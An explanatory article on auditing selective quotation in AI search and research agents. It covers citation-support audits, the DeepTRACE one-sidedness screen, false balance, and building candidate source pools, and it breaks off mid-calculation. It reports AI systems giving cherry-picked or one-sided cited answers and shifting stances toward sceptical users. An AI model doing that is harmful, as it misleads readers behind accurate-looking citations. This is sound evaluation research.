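# Measuring selective quotation when language models marshal sources for a conclusion

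## What selective quotation is and why checking citations misses it

Selective quotation, commonly known as cherry-picking, means citing real sources or passages that favour a conclusion while leaving out available contrary ones that would matter to the reader. It has become a practical problem for language models because many now search the web and attach a source to almost every sentence. Their answers look as if someone has checked them, and can mislead even when every citation is accurate.

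Suppose ten sound trials have tested whether a food supplement shortens colds. Five found that it does and five found no benefit. Someone asks a chatbot whether the supplement works. It answers yes, followed by four sentences that each correctly report one favourable trial and link to it. An evaluator checks the links and finds that all four load, all four pages concern the supplement and colds, and each sentence matches what its trial found. The answer scores four out of four, yet its reader comes away wrongly believing that the trials agree.

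Two kinds of system produce such answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search finds relevant passages, and the model writes its answer from them instead of relying only on its training. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that the basic method does not produce citations; developers have to add them. A research agent is a language model that searches in several rounds, opens documents and writes a long report with citations. Each search depends on what the earlier ones found.

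Evaluators of both kinds of system mostly measure citation support, which is whether a cited source backs the sentence it is attached to. Few people have time to read thousands of web pages, so the usual grader is a model judge, a second language model that receives the sentence and the source text and classifies whether the source supports the sentence.

### Neighbouring faults

Selective quotation comes in two forms. An answer can cite some relevant studies and skip others (selective citation), or use a source's favourable passage and drop its qualification (selective excerpting). The trials help to distinguish both forms from other failures that are easily confused with them.

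| Fault | What it would look like with the ten trials | Does checking each cited sentence catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The answer reports a result that appears nowhere in the trial it cites | Yes |
| Misattribution | The answer credits a finding about colds to a trial that studied influenza | Usually |
| Selective excerpting | A trial found shorter colds in smokers and no effect in anyone else; the answer mentions only the smokers | Sometimes |
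| Selective citation | The answer cites four favourable trials and none of the five contrary ones | No |
| Plain incompleteness | The answer cites two trials from each side and skips the other six | No |

Plain incompleteness is the hardest to tell from selective citation, because relevant sources are missing in both cases. Citation is selective when the missing sources are disproportionately those that disagree with the conclusion. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) compared the passages that two older models cited with those that experts had marked as relevant among the search results. GPT-4o used 49% of the relevant passages and Llama-3.1 used 28%. These figures show that the models missed a lot, but not whether the missing passages disagreed with the answers.

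A lopsided answer can also arise by luck. If a system drew four of the ten trials at random, it would get four favourable ones about 2% of the time, which is rare enough to raise suspicion. It would get three favourable and one contrary about 24% of the time, so a single answer with that split is weak evidence of selective quotation.

An omission also leaves no visible gap in the prose. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests model judges on research agents, treats "Evidence Omission" as a separate failure type and builds examples of it by deleting material. In one example, an agent's notes on whether a stimulating environment reduces brain inflammation in mice originally reported a review and an experiment that both found reductions. The altered version removes both and goes straight to the remark that the search mostly returned studies of ageing, but it still reads like a sensible research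 note.

### Why intent can stay out of the definition

Some definitions require intent. *Beware of deception* (2023) describes a half-truth as a partly true statement that "intentionally omits important details". That may suit a politician or a press office, whose motives someone can investigate, but it fits a language model poorly. The five contrary trials might be missing because the search engine ranked them low, because the wording of the question influenced the query, or because the model stopped reading too soon. The reason is rarely clear from the text of the answer, and the reader is equally misled in every case.

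The alternative is to define the fault by its effect. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does this for news previews by comparing the interpretation a preview invites with the one the full context supports. It treats a divergence between the two as the sign of a misleading omission. The same comparison works for a cited answer. A reader sees the answer first and then the ten trials. The omission counts if seeing the trials materially changes the reader's confidence in the conclusion or changes what the reader would do.

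Selective citation is also a recognized fault in research ethics. An earlier wording of the European code of conduct for researchers, reproduced in *Research misconduct according to the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), described the fault as citing selectively "to enhance own findings or to please". The current edition, ALLEA's *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), lists "Citing selectively or inaccurately" as an unacceptable practice without mentioning a purpose. It lists this separately from fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, the traditional core of misconduct.

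Defining selective quotation by its effect on readers has two drawbacks. Readers differ, and a pharmacist who already knows the contrary trials would not be fooled, so an auditor has to decide in advance which reader the answer is for. The definition also counts honest accidents as faults. That seems acceptable as long as the auditor claims only that a particular answer is misleading, which doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Saying that a system has a citation bias, meaning that a source's findings affect its chance of being cited independently of its relevance or quality, is a much larger claim. It requires evidence from many answers, as in the studies that test human authors for the same bias.

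### Legitimate reasons to leave a source out

An answer cannot cite everything and should not try to. ALLEA also condemns padding a bibliography to please editors or colleagues. An auditor has to rule out several innocent explanations before treating a missing trial as a fault.

An answer may omit a contrary trial because it is irrelevant, for example because it tested a different dose or measured how many colds people caught instead of how long the colds lasted. The trial may also be too poor in quality to be useful evidence, or the journal may have retracted it. It may be a duplicate, since researchers often publish several papers from one group of patients. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting such papers as independent evidence. If two of the five contrary papers describe the same patients, there are only four contrary trials. Finally, the answer may be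 too short to include every trial.

The first four reasons hold only if the system applies them evenly. If it excludes a contrary trial for having 40 participants, it must also exclude a favourable trial of the same size. For this reason, systematic reviewers, who collect all the studies on a question by a fixed procedure, record why they included or excluded each study. A chatbot's answer normally has no such record, so the auditor has to reconstruct the reasons and then check whether they would have excluded studies on both sides.

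Lack of space is the weakest excuse for selective quotation, because it explains only why an answer cites four trials instead of ten, not why all four support the same conclusion. Even a very short answer has room to mention that five other trials found no benefit.

Not every answer needs to give both sides equal space. If nine good trials supported the supplement and one small, badly run trial did not, leaving out the weak trial would make little difference to the reader, while giving it half the answer would make the evidence for the supplement look weaker than it is.

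### What citation audits measure

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Their software paired each claim in the reports with the page it cited, then checked whether the link opened, whether the page covered the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts, numbers and dates. A model judged the last two checks, and it failed a claim on the third if the page contradicted it, did not contain it or left the matter uncertain.

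For the strongest models, links worked more than 94% of the time and pages were relevant more than 80% of the time, but factual accuracy ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell with more searching. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. A developer who tunes an agent on citation accuracy alone therefore has a reason to keep its searches short, which makes it less likely to reach the contrary trials.

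The largest of these audits covers ten systems from five companies. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 real questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to each system and collected 112,000 responses. They then tried to download every page that the responses cited. About 37% of the citations led to pages they could not retrieve, and after some filtering they had 761,495 pairs to grade. Each pair received three scores:

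- **Alignment:** whether the purpose of the page suits the question. An advertisement cited for a factual question fails. The failure rate was 5.1%.
- **Suitability:** whether this type of source is credible for the subject. A personal blog cited on a medical matter fails. The failure rate was 27.1%.
- **Fidelity:** whether the sentence reflects the page. The failure rate was 30.6%, with a range from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for GPT-5 mini.

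The fidelity score has five levels, but only two count as failures. The judge, GPT-4o mini, rated 24.5% of citations as fabricated (the claim is nowhere on the page) and 6.1% as misattributed, which together make up the 30.6% failure rate. It rated 61.2% as supported, 7.1% as "amplified", which includes sentences that drop a source's "may" or "in some cases", and 1.1% as "contradicted", meaning that the page argues the opposite of the sentence. Amplified and contradicted citations don't count as failures, on the reasoning that a reader who opens the page can find the claim there in some form. Yet these 8.2% are the citations closest to selective excerpting. The judge's instructions also accept a sentence that reports "one valid aspect of a multi-faceted source", so the trial that helped only smokers could pass as fully supported.

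Newer systems' citations seem to support their claims more often. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found unfaithful citations in 6.4% of cases where a model relied on search-result snippets alone and in 2.3% of cases where it cited a page it had opened. Its tasks differed from those in the earlier audits, so the comparison is loose. Even if the rate fell to zero, checking citations would still miss selective quotation, as it does in the supplement answer, where every citation is faithful.

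Neither large audit can detect selective citation. A support score is the number of supported pairs divided by the number of pairs, and a source that the answer never cited forms no pair, so omitting it does not lower the score. The one-sided answer scores 4 out of 4, and an answer that accurately cited four trials from each side would score 8 out of 8. Suitability does not help either, because it is based on the type of source and not the source's position, so a favourable trial and a contrary one in the same journal get the same mark.

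Some measures even improve when a response leaves sources out. One, which Seo and colleagues also report, is the share of responses with at least one failed citation. On fidelity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fail at almost the same rate per citation, 13.1% and 12.3%. But Sonnet averages 12.7 graded citations per response and Haiku 5.3, so 62.9% of Sonnet's responses contain a fidelity failure, compared with 35.6% of Haiku's. If a system's citations each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, an answer that cites four favourable trials has a 66% chance of containing no failed citations. Adding four contrary trials would make the answer fairer but cut that chance to 43%.

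The wider set of metrics has much the same gap. Schreieder and colleagues sorted 300 metrics by what they measure: attribution, citation, correctness, linguistic quality, preservation of an earlier draft, relevance and retrieval. Citation recall comes closest to measuring selective quotation. It is the share of a reference list of correct sources that an answer cites. If the list contains all ten trials, the one-sided answer has a recall of 40%, and so does an answer that cites two trials from each side. Schreieder and colleagues call the citation behaviour of language models underexplored and suggest that the models may share the biases of human authors.

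A few audits go beyond checking citations. DeepTRACE scores whether an answer to a debated question is one-sided. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compares a report's conclusions with everything in the documents it cites, but not with documents it left out.

### What an auditor has to establish

To show that an answer quoted selectively, an auditor has to answer four questions in order, because each depends on the one before.

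1. What could the answer have cited? Here that means the ten trials, minus any with a legitimate reason for exclusion. The auditor has to fix this set before judging the answer, or the audit can become selective too.
2. Which of those sources did it cite? Four.
3. Does the difference follow the conclusion? The answer cited four of the five trials that agree with it and none of the five that disagree. One such answer may be bad luck, so the auditor needs the same comparison across many questions.
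4. Where did the contrary sources drop out? The search may never have returned them, the agent may have seen their titles and opened other pages, or it may have read them and left them out of the report. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) notes that a report can faithfully summarise what an agent read and still point away from the available evidence, and that inspecting the report alone cannot locate the cause. For that the auditor needs a record of the search.

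## Screening an answer for one-sidedness

The easiest test for selective quotation needs only the question and the answer. An auditor splits the answer into statements, labels each one as for, against or neutral towards a claim, and flags the answer if one side is missing. In the supplement example, every sentence of the answer supports the claim that the supplement shortens colds, so the auditor can flag it without looking for the other six trials. A model judge can split the answers and label the statements, which makes it practical to screen thousands of answers.

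### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes the best-documented version of this test as one of its eight measures. The measures are based on an earlier study in which people using AI search tools complained, among other things, that answers to opinionated questions left out viewpoints.

They put 303 questions to public search engines and research agents. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135 of these. The other 168 are debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public controversies, and only these count towards one-sidedness. Browser scripts collected each answer with its citations and its list of sources. The processing then ran as follows:

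1. A model judge splits the answer into statements and marks filler such as "That's a great question!" as irrelevant.
2. On debate questions, the judge sorts the statements into those that agree with the view implied by the question, those that disagree and those that are neutral.
3. The judge rates how confident the answer sounds, from 1 to 5.
4. Software downloads the text of every listed source. About 15% of the pages fail to load and drop out of the calculations that need their text.
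5. The software builds a citation matrix, a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell is filled if the statement cites the source.
6. The judge fills in a second grid of the same shape, the factual support matrix. Here a cell is filled if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there.

An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one agreeing and one disagreeing statement. A system's score is the percentage of its debate answers that are one-sided. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call a score below 20% acceptable and a score of 40% or more problematic.

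The two matrices are used for the citation measures, not for this label. In the paper's worked example, an answer has seven statements and five sources. Three statements are for and two against, so the answer is not one-sided. Four of its seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4 out of 7. The support matrix has ten filled cells, and the answer cites the source in four of them, so its "thoroughness" is 4 out of 10.

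Human raters checked parts of this process. Two annotators rated the confidence of 100 answers, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.72. For 100 judgements of whether a source supports a statement, the correlation was 0.62. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report no such check for the for-and-against labels, the only labels that determine whether an answer is one-sided. The main text names GPT-5 as the default judge, but an appendix names GPT-4 as the model compared with people. Before reusing the method, it would help to have people label a sample of statements as for or against.

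### Results from August 2025

The figures describe the systems as they stood on 27 August 2025.

| System | One-sided answers | One-sided and maximally confident | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat ARI (research agent) | 0.0% | not given | 39 |
| Bing Copilot (search) | 48.7% | 29.5% | 11 |
| You.com (search) | 51.6% | 19.4% | 14 |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 142 |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 53 |
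| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 24 |
| Perplexity (search) | 83.4% | 81.6% | 19 |
| GPT-4.5 (search) | 90.4% | 70.7% | 12 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 37 |

Longer research did not reliably produce more balanced answers. Perplexity's deep research mode was one-sided less often than its ordinary search, but Copilot's slower mode, Think Deeper, was one-sided almost twice as often as its search. A cautious tone did not mean an answer was balanced, either. Think Deeper never sounded maximally confident in a one-sided answer, yet it gave only one side in nearly every case.

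YouChat ARI's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an opposing statement counts as the other side even if no source supports it. Its reports listed 199 sources on average, but 63% of the relevant statements were not supported by any of them.

*DeepTRACE* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 with these same August 2025 results, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on 2026 systems. The table is therefore a poor guide to current products and is more useful for showing how the measure behaves.

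### Errors in both directions

An answer can pass this screen with a single perfunctory opposing sentence. A report with 141 statements in favour of a claim and one against it gets the same DeepTRACE score as a report with 71 on each side. The supplement answer would pass if it added "some people notice no difference", even though it still cited none of the five contrary trials.

The measure also favours long answers. Suppose that each statement has a 5% chance of opposing the question's slant, independently of the others. An answer of 12 statements would then contain no opposing statement 54% of the time, and an answer of 142 statements less than 0.1% of the time. This makes the 54.7% for GPT-5 deep research rather surprising. Either many of its very long reports contained no opposing statement at all, or the judge overlooked some. (The average of 142 covers all 303 questions, so the debate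 reports may have been shorter.)

A judge could overlook opposing material when it appears as a concession. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues reproduce a GPT-5 report on why bottled water should stay legal, as an example of a one-sided answer. One sentence in the report describes bottled water's environmental impact as "real" but "relatively modest", which concedes a point to the other side and also dismisses it. A judge that labels whole sentences has to count this one as either supporting or opposing. If the report contains no other opposing statement, that label determines whether the report passes.

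The definition counts an answer containing only neutral statements as one-sided, because it presents neither side. It does the same for a refusal to discuss the subject. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by excluding refusals, blocked answers and unreadable judgements from its score and reporting them separately.

A bigger difficulty is that the wording of a question can ask for only one side. One of DeepTRACE's questions is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer that gives only reasons why it can't arguably does what was asked. It would still be better to mention that the premise is disputed, but leaving this out is less serious than it would be in reply to "Can alternative energy replace fossil fuels?" The bottled-water example has the same problem. GPT-5 deep research argued for a ban when asked why there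 should be one, and against it when asked why there should not. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) summarises earlier studies that also found that answers leaned the same way as the question.

DeepTRACE's percentages therefore reflect both the systems' tendencies and the slant of the questions. Separating the two requires an experiment with paired questions. For a simple screen, an auditor can word the question neutrally and write down the claim that the judge uses to label each statement. This would require a small change to DeepTRACE's instructions to the judge, which describe the question as opinionated.

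Even with these repairs, the score takes no account of the evidence, which is its deepest limitation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues state that they did not evaluate whether answers were right. A missing side is a reasonable warning sign when the evidence is divided, but it may be a sign of a good answer when the question is settled.

### False balance

Suppose someone asks whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. The screen flags an answer that says yes and explains the evidence, because every statement in it supports the claim. A second answer spends three paragraphs on that evidence and three on scientists who doubt it, and concludes that experts are divided. This answer passes, although it is much more misleading than the first.

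The second answer is an example of false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one of them. It often comes from a journalist's honest wish to be fair, which interest groups can exploit to create doubt. Some AI developers have rules against it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model of that name, states that over 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, and counts it as a failure to suggest that this consensus is in dispute.

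False balance can result from selective citation. If 97 of 100 sound studies attribute global warming to humans, an answer that cites three studies on each side scores well on the screen, even though it uses all the contrary studies and only about 3% of the supporting ones.

How often AI systems do this is uncertain, partly because studies measure it differently. The most concrete examples come from a February 2025 audit in which researchers asked chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* reports that, when asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often called them unproven but still suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets. The researchers rated about half of all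 answers as somewhat or highly problematic, but that is not a rate of false balance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that they also scored accuracy and completeness, and designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored six systems on vaccine safety, using a scale from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). The target was 10, so a system could not improve its result by taking a middle position. Grok was the outlier, averaging 6.98 when the user had revealed no opinion, 5.21 with strongly sceptical users and 3.71 with moderately sceptical ones. Gemma refused to answer strongly sceptical users 47% of the time. When it did answer sceptics, it averaged about 8, compared with at least 9.9 for other users. A single model judge produced all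 the scores, and a 7 could reflect either an outright error or false balance.

Smaller models did better in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026), which tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on climate change, vaccines and evolution. They produced almost no false balance, even when users expressed doubt. One of them, Llama, gave sceptical users firmer statements of the climate consensus but slightly weaker rebuttals of vaccine myths. Together, these studies suggest that false balance is not the default on settled questions but varies by system, subject and user, so an auditor can't assume that an answer is free of it.

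### Three standards of fair representation

The screen checks whether an answer includes both sides, which is one standard of fairness. There are at least two others, and the same answer can meet one standard and fail another.

**Both sides present.** This standard suits questions about values, which evidence can't settle. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested it on 20 divisive American issues with 7,434 participants. They chose questions such as whether to tax carbon over ones such as whether the climate is changing. Their balanced answers gave each side a paragraph of equal length and took no position. On a scale from 0 to 1, these answers earned an average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. They were the best type of answer at winning high and equal approval on 60% of issues, while the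 next type was best on 15%.

Few participants objected to false balance. It came up in 10% of comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, compared with 6% for the models' ordinary answers. But people strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers and 7% of ordinary ones, so the complaint arose in roughly 0.4% of ratings for each type of answer.

The standard becomes risky when anything can qualify as a side. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to pair coverage with validity:

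$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Here *M* is the set of viewpoints in the answer and *H* is a reference set of viewpoints that people actually hold or consider defensible. If *H* contains four viewpoints and the answer gives three of them plus one that nobody would defend, coverage and validity are both 75%. Adding more views outside *H* lowers validity and leaves coverage unchanged. Someone still has to draw up *H*, and on a factual question popular support is a poor reason for including a view.

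**Shares matching the evidence.** Under this standard, an answer about ten trials that split evenly should give each result about half the weight, and an answer about warming should give dissent very little weight. The argument for this standard is that readers judge a body of evidence by the part they see. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who shows policy makers only a selection of genuine results, which can mislead them because the selection no longer reflects the evidence as a whole. The paper concludes that policy makers and the public need a complete, unbiased sample of studies, especially when evidence is equivocal or hard to get. It notes that journalists also curate evidence when they share research from both sides in an effort to be fair.

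Deciding what to count is difficult. If the five favourable supplement trials had 300 participants between them and the five contrary trials had 3,000, the favourable share would be 50% by trials and 9% by participants. Quoting sources in proportion can also give an important finding too little weight. If nine short trials found a drug effective and one long trial found liver damage, the long trial would deserve more than a tenth of the reader's attention.

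**Disclosure of material disagreement.** An answer may reach a firm conclusion and spend most of its space defending it, as long as it reports any contrary evidence that would change a reasonable reader's confidence or actions, and how strong that evidence is. Adding "Five other trials of similar quality found no benefit" would fix the supplement answer, but adding only "Some experts disagree" would not, because the reader can't tell how much the disagreement matters.

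This standard works for short answers and follows from defining selective quotation by its effect on the reader. It also requires the most judgement, because the auditor has to know what contrary evidence exists and how good it is.

| Standard | Supplement answer citing only favourable trials | Climate answer that says yes and omits fringe dissent | Climate answer split half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
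| Both sides present | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Shares matching the evidence | Fails | Passes, roughly | Fails |
| Disclosure of material disagreement | Fails | Passes | Fails, because it misstates the strength of the dissent |

Disclosure is the best standard for factual questions, with evidence shares as a rough check. The presence of both sides is better reserved for questions of value. Many questions mix the two. For example, whether to ban bottled water depends partly on how much waste a ban would prevent, which is a factual question, and partly on how far a government should restrict what people buy, which is a question of value. An auditor can split such a question and apply the appropriate standard to each part.

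### Ranking answers for a closer audit

Only the weakest of the three standards can be applied using the answer alone, which limits what a flag can prove. *Differential Bias* (2022) goes further, arguing that nobody can decide whether a single text is one-sided, only whether it is more or less one-sided than another. People's reactions partly support this. Stray and colleagues tested balanced answers that gave both sides the same amount of space, yet 45% of comments from participants who strongly disliked them complained of one-sidedness.

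A graded score works better for ranking than DeepTRACE's yes or no. One option is to divide the number of opposing statements by the number that take either side. The paper's worked example would score 2 out of 5, or 40%, and the report with one opposing statement among 142 would score 0.7%. To keep a report from passing because of unsupported opposition, the auditor can also ignore opposing statements that have no citation or whose cited source does not support them. DeepTRACE's two matrices already record this information.

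A model judge can grade balance directly, but its grade gives a person less to check than statement labels do. The evaluation instructions in *Super Research* (2026) include a 0-to-10 score for whether a report gives multiple perspectives on controversial issues. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) counts balanced discussion in its grade for comprehensiveness. On that grade, four commercial research agents scored between 3.16 and 3.80 out of 4, and Gemini, which DeepTRACE found one-sided on 80% of debate questions, got 3.65. The two studies used different questions, so the results don't strictly conflict. But the grades make it hard to tell reports apart, because the judge differed from human experts by an average of 0.72 points across the five quality grades, while the best and worst systems were only 0.64 points apart on comprehensiveness.

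Averages across many questions can reveal a consistent lean. Yang and colleagues score each answer +1, 0 or −1 and take the mean over 210 controversial questions, because they see a systematic pattern as a problem but not a single answer in favour. However, opposing one-sided answers cancel out in the mean. A system that argued flatly in favour on 105 questions and flatly against on the other 105 would score 0, the same as one that gave 210 balanced answers. A system that agrees with whatever the question implies could produce that result, so it makes sense to report the share of one-sided answers alongside the mean.

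An auditor with limited time would start with the lowest-ranked answers to questions on which informed people are known to disagree. The auditor should also check a random sample of answers that passed, since answers with token sentences or false balance end up in that group. For each answer, the auditor then needs to search for the sources it could have cited (the candidate pool). The search would turn up five contrary trials for the supplement answer. For the plain answer about global warming, it would turn up little that a reader needed to know, and the auditor could drop the flag.

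## Building and labelling the set of sources the answer could have cited

An auditor who has already flagged an answer as one-sided has a motive to find sources that prove it. Systematic reviewers have a similar problem, because they usually know something about the evidence before they start collecting it. So they decide what will count as evidence before they look at what it shows, and an auditor can copy most of their method.

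### How systematic reviewers settle the evidence first

Much of the method comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care. In the Cochrane Handbook chapter *Starting a review*, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) warn that reviewers' prior knowledge can influence how they define the question and which studies they accept. Reviewers therefore write a protocol setting out the question and methods, and preferably publish it before they know which studies exist.

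A question about a treatment normally has four parts: who receives it, what they receive, what the researchers compare it with and which outcome they measure. For the supplement, these might be healthy adults with a new cold, the supplement, a placebo and the number of days until the symptoms end. The inclusion rules follow from the question, so they exclude a trial in children regardless of its results.

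Lasserson and colleagues tell reviewers not to restrict their search by language or publication status, since researchers sometimes choose where or in what language to publish because of their results. Reviewers also search several databases, because each has gaps. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that the medical databases Embase and MEDLINE, combined with Web of Science, yielded 96% of the references in a set of reviews. Any single review, though, still had a 30% chance of missing more than 5% of its references. The 30% figure matters more to an auditor examining one answer.

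Reviewers then screen what they found, first by title and abstract and then by full text. The standards in Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* require at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies, which catches mistakes and limits the influence of one person's preferences. They must also agree beforehand how to settle disagreements. Reviewers must list any rejected study that a reader might expect to see and give a reason for rejecting it.

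Another of these standards forbids dropping a study merely because its results are not in a usable form. This matters for audits because researchers who found no effect may report only that the difference was "not significant" and give no figures. Dropping studies without figures could therefore remove contrary trials more often than favourable ones.

*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that a systematic review should report. They include the inclusion rules, every source searched and the date of the last search, the full search terms, how many people screened each record, and any changes to the protocol. Page and colleagues warn against using the list to judge the quality of a review, since a poor search can be reported in full. An auditor can still use it as a checklist of what to record.

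### Turning the method into an audit

For an AI answer, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Save the answer, the sources it lists, the exact question, the date and the name and version of the system.
2. Write down the claim to be tested, based on the user's question. An answer may have quietly narrowed the question, for example to smokers, and an auditor who starts from the answer would inherit that choice.
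3. Write the inclusion rules. On the open web, these must also say which kinds of source count. A government page may be good evidence of what the law is, while a blog post about a trial is at best a pointer to the trial.
4. Search in at least two ways, using neutral wording, and record each query with its date and results.
5. Give the results to two screeners who have not seen the answer. Record a reason for each source they reject after reading it in full.
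6. Label each remaining source by position, quality and underlying study, still without showing the labellers which sources the answer cited.
7. Match the answer's citations to the finished pool.

Screeners and labellers work without seeing the answer, which is the main addition to what reviewers do. Someone who knows that the answer left out a particular trial may be more inclined to call that trial relevant.

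The final step, matching the references in a model's answer to the passages it received, is fairly reliable. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, annotators who did this had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether a passage was relevant was lower, with an alpha of 0.76.

Sometimes the answer cites a suitable source that the auditor's search missed. Adding only that source biases the pool. Suppose the search finds four of the five favourable supplement trials and four of the five contrary ones, and the missing favourable trial is among the four that the answer cited. Adding it raises the share of favourable trials cited from 3 of 4 to 4 of 5, while the missing contrary trial stays out because the answer didn't cite it. A better response is to work out why the search missed the source,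 repeat the search with broader terms and include all the suitable sources it finds on either side. If the broader search still misses the cited source, the auditor can report the result with and without it.

### Three candidate pools

An auditor can build a candidate pool from an independent search, the documents the system itself retrieved, or the studies included in an existing systematic review.

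Suppose the system's search returned six of the ten supplement trials: the four it cited and two contrary ones. A systematic review from two years earlier included seven trials, three of them contrary. The auditor's own search found nine, missing one contrary trial.

| Pool | Omitted contrary trials it reveals | What it is good at revealing | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system retrieved | 2 of 5 | Sources that the system had available and did not cite | Everything its search missed |
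| Independent search | 4 of 5 | Sources lost during either the search or the writing | Sources that the auditor also missed |
| Existing review | 3 of 5 | Established studies that specialists judged relevant | Newer studies and anything outside the review's rules |

The retrieved pool is the easiest to build if the developer provides a record of the search. It is also the fairest test of how the system chose among documents, because every document in it was available to the system. But a very incomplete answer can look thorough when judged only against what the search found. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, each model received 16 retrieved passages per question, which together covered only 33% of the statements a correct answer had to contain. Even a model that used all 16 perfectly would have lacked support for the other two-thirds.

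That study also shows how a definition of relevance can exclude contrary evidence. Annotators called a passage relevant only if it fully or partly supported at least one statement in the reference answer. That definition suited the study's purpose, which was to check whether the search had found what a correct answer needed. In an audit of selective quotation, annotators using it would label a sound passage irrelevant for disagreeing with the reference answer, and the passage would be removed from the pool. An audit therefore has to judge relevance by whether a source addresses the question.

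An existing systematic review supplies a pool of sources that specialists have already found, screened and assessed. Test collections such as MS2, which pairs medical reviews with the studies they included, provide many such pools. But many questions people ask chatbots have no systematic review, and the closest one may cover a different dose or age group. The system may also have found the same review and copied its list of studies, in which case the answer will look complete even if it omits everything published since.

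Existing reviews can also be used to check an independent search, by counting how many of the sources they include the search finds. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes this check, known as relative recall, using the trials included in 105 reviews. Of 1,456 trials indexed in MEDLINE, the best of three search filters found 98% and the weakest 91%. Even the best filter missed at least one trial in 19 of the reviews. The recall is "relative" because the search is compared with what earlier reviewers found, and they may have missed sources too.

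For most audits, the independent search provides the best main pool, and an existing review can serve as a check on it. The retrieved pool becomes useful later, when the auditor wants to know at which stage the contrary trials were left out.

### Dates, paywalls and changing results

A system can't cite a trial published after it wrote the answer, so the pool should stop at the date of the answer. The same cut-off applies to retractions. If a journal retracted a favourable trial in June, citing it in March was not an error. An existing review stops earlier, at the date of its last search, which Page and colleagues ask authors to report. The auditor has to search for anything published between that date and the date of the answer.

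Paywalled sources are harder to label, because a source can exist without being available to read. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) reviewed research on what people's gaze means to others. They selected 922 papers to read in full but could not obtain 63 of them. They recorded the eligibility of those 63 as unknown rather than assuming they were irrelevant.

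An auditor can record whether each source was free to read, available only as an abstract, or closed. Closed trials with contrary results still belong in the pool if the auditor is testing whether the answer misled its reader. To test whether the system prefers sources that agree with it, the fairer comparison uses only sources the system could have read. An abstract is often enough to cite a trial's main result, so having only the abstract is a weak excuse for leaving the trial out.

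Web search results can change from day to day and may depend on the user's location. If an auditor runs the search a month later, it may return pages that the system could not have retrieved, and pages that the system did retrieve may have changed or disappeared. Running the independent search on the same day as the question reduces this problem, and saving a copy of every page lets other people check the labels later. For a heavily used product, it also makes sense to repeat both the question and the search on several days, since one day's results may be unusual.

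### Estimating what the pool lacks

Comparing two searches gives an idea of how many relevant sources both missed. Suppose one search finds 32 relevant sources and a second finds 26, with 18 in common. The auditor then has 32 + 26 − 18 = 40 different sources.

The second search found 18 of the first search's 32 sources, or 56%. If it is equally good at finding all the others, its 26 sources are about 56% of everything there is to find, which gives a total of about 46:

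$$N \approx \frac{32 \times 26}{18} \approx 46$$

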